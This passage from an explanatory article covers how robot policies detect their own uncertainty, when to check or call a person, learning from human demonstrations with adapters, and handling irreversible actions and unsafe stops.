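- Ask about the grasp first: 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 64 seconds

The robot should ask about the mug first, because that question takes so little time.

A quick look can also prevent needless calls to a person. In the earlier example of a robot that fails in 5% of its attempts, an alarm could have only a 24% chance of being right. If a call takes 120 seconds of a person's time and a reliable look takes 5 seconds, looking first takes an average of 5 + 0.24 × 120, or about 34 seconds per alarm, compared with 120 seconds for calling every time.

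Developers have to count the help a robot receives when they evaluate it. As *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out, success can rise because the robot hands more actions to an expert. A robot that asks for help at every step may complete every task even if it can't reliably detect any errors.

### The Munich robot

Help is more valuable if the robot learns from it. In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops and waits for a person when it is unsure. The person works through the unfamiliar movement with the robot, and the researchers retrain the policy on those cases, according to the press release, idw's *"Self-reflective" Robot Recognizes Its Limitations* (2026). Ralf Römer, who co-leads the work, says this reduces the amount of training by up to 20%.

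The press release doesn't name a paper, but the description closely matches work by Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*. Schoellig is also an author. Their method estimates uncertainty by comparing several copies of a policy trained on the same data. Each copy turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps, and at each step its network outputs a velocity v, which describes how the chunk should change next. For two copies, the score is:

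disagreement = average over the steps of s/(1 − s) × ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here, s measures progress from noise (0) to a finished chunk (1). The factor s/(1 − s) rises from 0.25 at s = 0.2 to 4 at s = 0.8, so the same difference counts 16 times as much at the later point. With more than two copies, the software averages the score over all pairs.

This measure can distinguish a lack of knowledge from a choice between equally good actions. If a mug has two good grasps, each copy may split its predictions between them in the same way, so the copies disagree little even though FIPER's entropy would be high. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the copies may predict different movements because their training data didn't determine what to do. A human demonstration would help only in the second case.

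Römer and colleagues report that the measure was eight percentage points more accurate than existing methods at detecting failures. They also used it to decide which tasks and starting positions people should demonstrate. On three real tasks, this raised the robot's final success rate from 39% to 47% with the same number of demonstrations. The result supports training on uncertain cases, although the robot still failed more than half the time.

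*RECALL* (2026) also found that demonstrations from uncertain states improved a VLA more than unguided ones. Retraining can make a policy forget older skills, and mixing earlier training data with the new data was the most reliable remedy in that study. The Munich team instead stores each new skill in an adapter, a small addition to the network, and selects the one that the task needs. *CLARE* (2026) similarly adds or reuses adapters, without access to the old training data.

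### Irreversible actions and unsafe stops

Once the robot pours water into a cup that already contains something else, it can't separate the two. AquaMend treats the cost of undoing such an action as infinite. If a correction would require undoing one, the software has to escalate the problem, for example to a person. Looking again can still help, because it may show that the alarm was false.

In 1,200 simulated episodes that included irreversible actions, AquaMend succeeded half the time and escalated the problem half the time. A version that was told exactly which beliefs were wrong had the same success rate, so better diagnosis after the action wouldn't have raised it.

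The robot should therefore check more carefully just before an irreversible action. In the pouring example, it can still cancel the pour without losing time. If choosing another cup also takes no time, a 5-second look is worthwhile when the chance of an 80-second mistake is above 6.25%. If correcting the error takes 40 seconds, the chance must be above 12.5%.

Stopping can also cause harm. If an arm freezes while tilting a jug, the water keeps flowing, so the robot has to turn the jug upright before stopping. A wheeled robot that stops in a doorway may block someone's way, and a pan left on the heat while the robot waits for help may burn. The designers of the forest drone prepared its emergency manoeuvres in advance. Developers of other robots also need to work out which safe position the robot can reach from each stage of a task and how long it can wait there.
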